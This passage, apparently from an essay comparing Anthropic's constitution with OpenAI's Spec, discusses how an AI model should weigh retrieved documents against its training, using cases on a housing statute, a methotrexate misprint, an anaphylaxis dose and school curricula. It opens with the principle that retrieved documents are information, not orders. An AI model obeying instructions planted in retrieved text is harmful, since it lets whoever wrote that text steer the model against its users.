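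Claude has to treat retrieved documents as information, not orders, and judge how reliable each one is. The constitution says Claude's confidence should match the evidence, even when Claude then disagrees with official scientific or government bodies. This leaves more to the AI system's judgement than anything in the quoted parts of OpenAI's text. Claude may also answer within a framework that is clear from the context, such as explaining what a religion teaches without endorsing it, which suits questions about a curriculum.

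Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's document as more concerned with character. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Both companies can also amend their documents, so a hospital that relies on a model to report disagreements needs to test each new version.

### A statute, a dose and a science lesson

Until 1 May 2026, section 21 of the Housing Act 1988 let private landlords in England end a tenancy with two months' notice and no reason. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant about this that December, and the assistant retrieves the current law but its model learned the old rule in training. The assistant should follow the current text, give its date, and leave out the old rule, because the statute in force determines the answer.

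The model's training can help the assistant check whether the text is still in force. If the assistant's database dates from April 2026 and the model's training data includes the May change, the assistant should warn the landlord and look for the current version. If he served his notice before May, the older text may be the right one. If the assistant can't tell which version applies, it should refer him to a housing adviser.

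A dose calls for more caution. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and some have died after taking it daily by mistake. A misprint in a hospital's guideline could turn "weekly" into "daily". On this question m is very close to 1, since almost every text the model learned from gives the dose as weekly. If the assistant followed the guideline without comment, it could kill someone. Adding a note would still put the lethal instruction first and rely on a busy nurse to read the note. If the assistant quietly substituted the right dose, the patient would be safe, but the misprint would remain for the next reader.

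The assistant should therefore withhold the daily dose, explain the conflict and refer the nurse to a pharmacist. A day's delay in starting a weekly drug rarely does harm. The hospital should report the misprint. If the guideline's starting dose were 10 milligrams a week and the model would otherwise have answered 15, both doses would be plausible, and the committee might have had a good reason for its choice. The assistant should then follow the guideline and briefly mention the difference.

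Delay is especially dangerous in anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, because the patient needs adrenaline within minutes. If a British guideline gives an adult dose of 0.5 milligrams and the assistant would otherwise have answered 0.3 milligrams, the dose in many auto-injectors, it should state the guideline's dose at once. Delaying the answer with a referral or a long explanation would do more harm than the difference between the doses.

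England's curriculum has eight- and nine-year-olds sort materials into solids, liquids and gases, although physicists recognise other states of matter, including plasma, which makes up most of the Sun. As with the lesson on electron shells, an AI system should give a teacher this lesson without correcting it, but if a pupil asks whether there are only three states, it should say that there are more.

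Silent deference would be much harder to defend if a ministry ordered schools to teach that a well-documented massacre never happened. An assistant could report what the curriculum requires, but it should tell a pupil who asks about the massacre what historians have found. A government that imposed such a lesson might also ban that answer, and the developer would then have to choose between supplying an assistant that misleads children and not supplying one.
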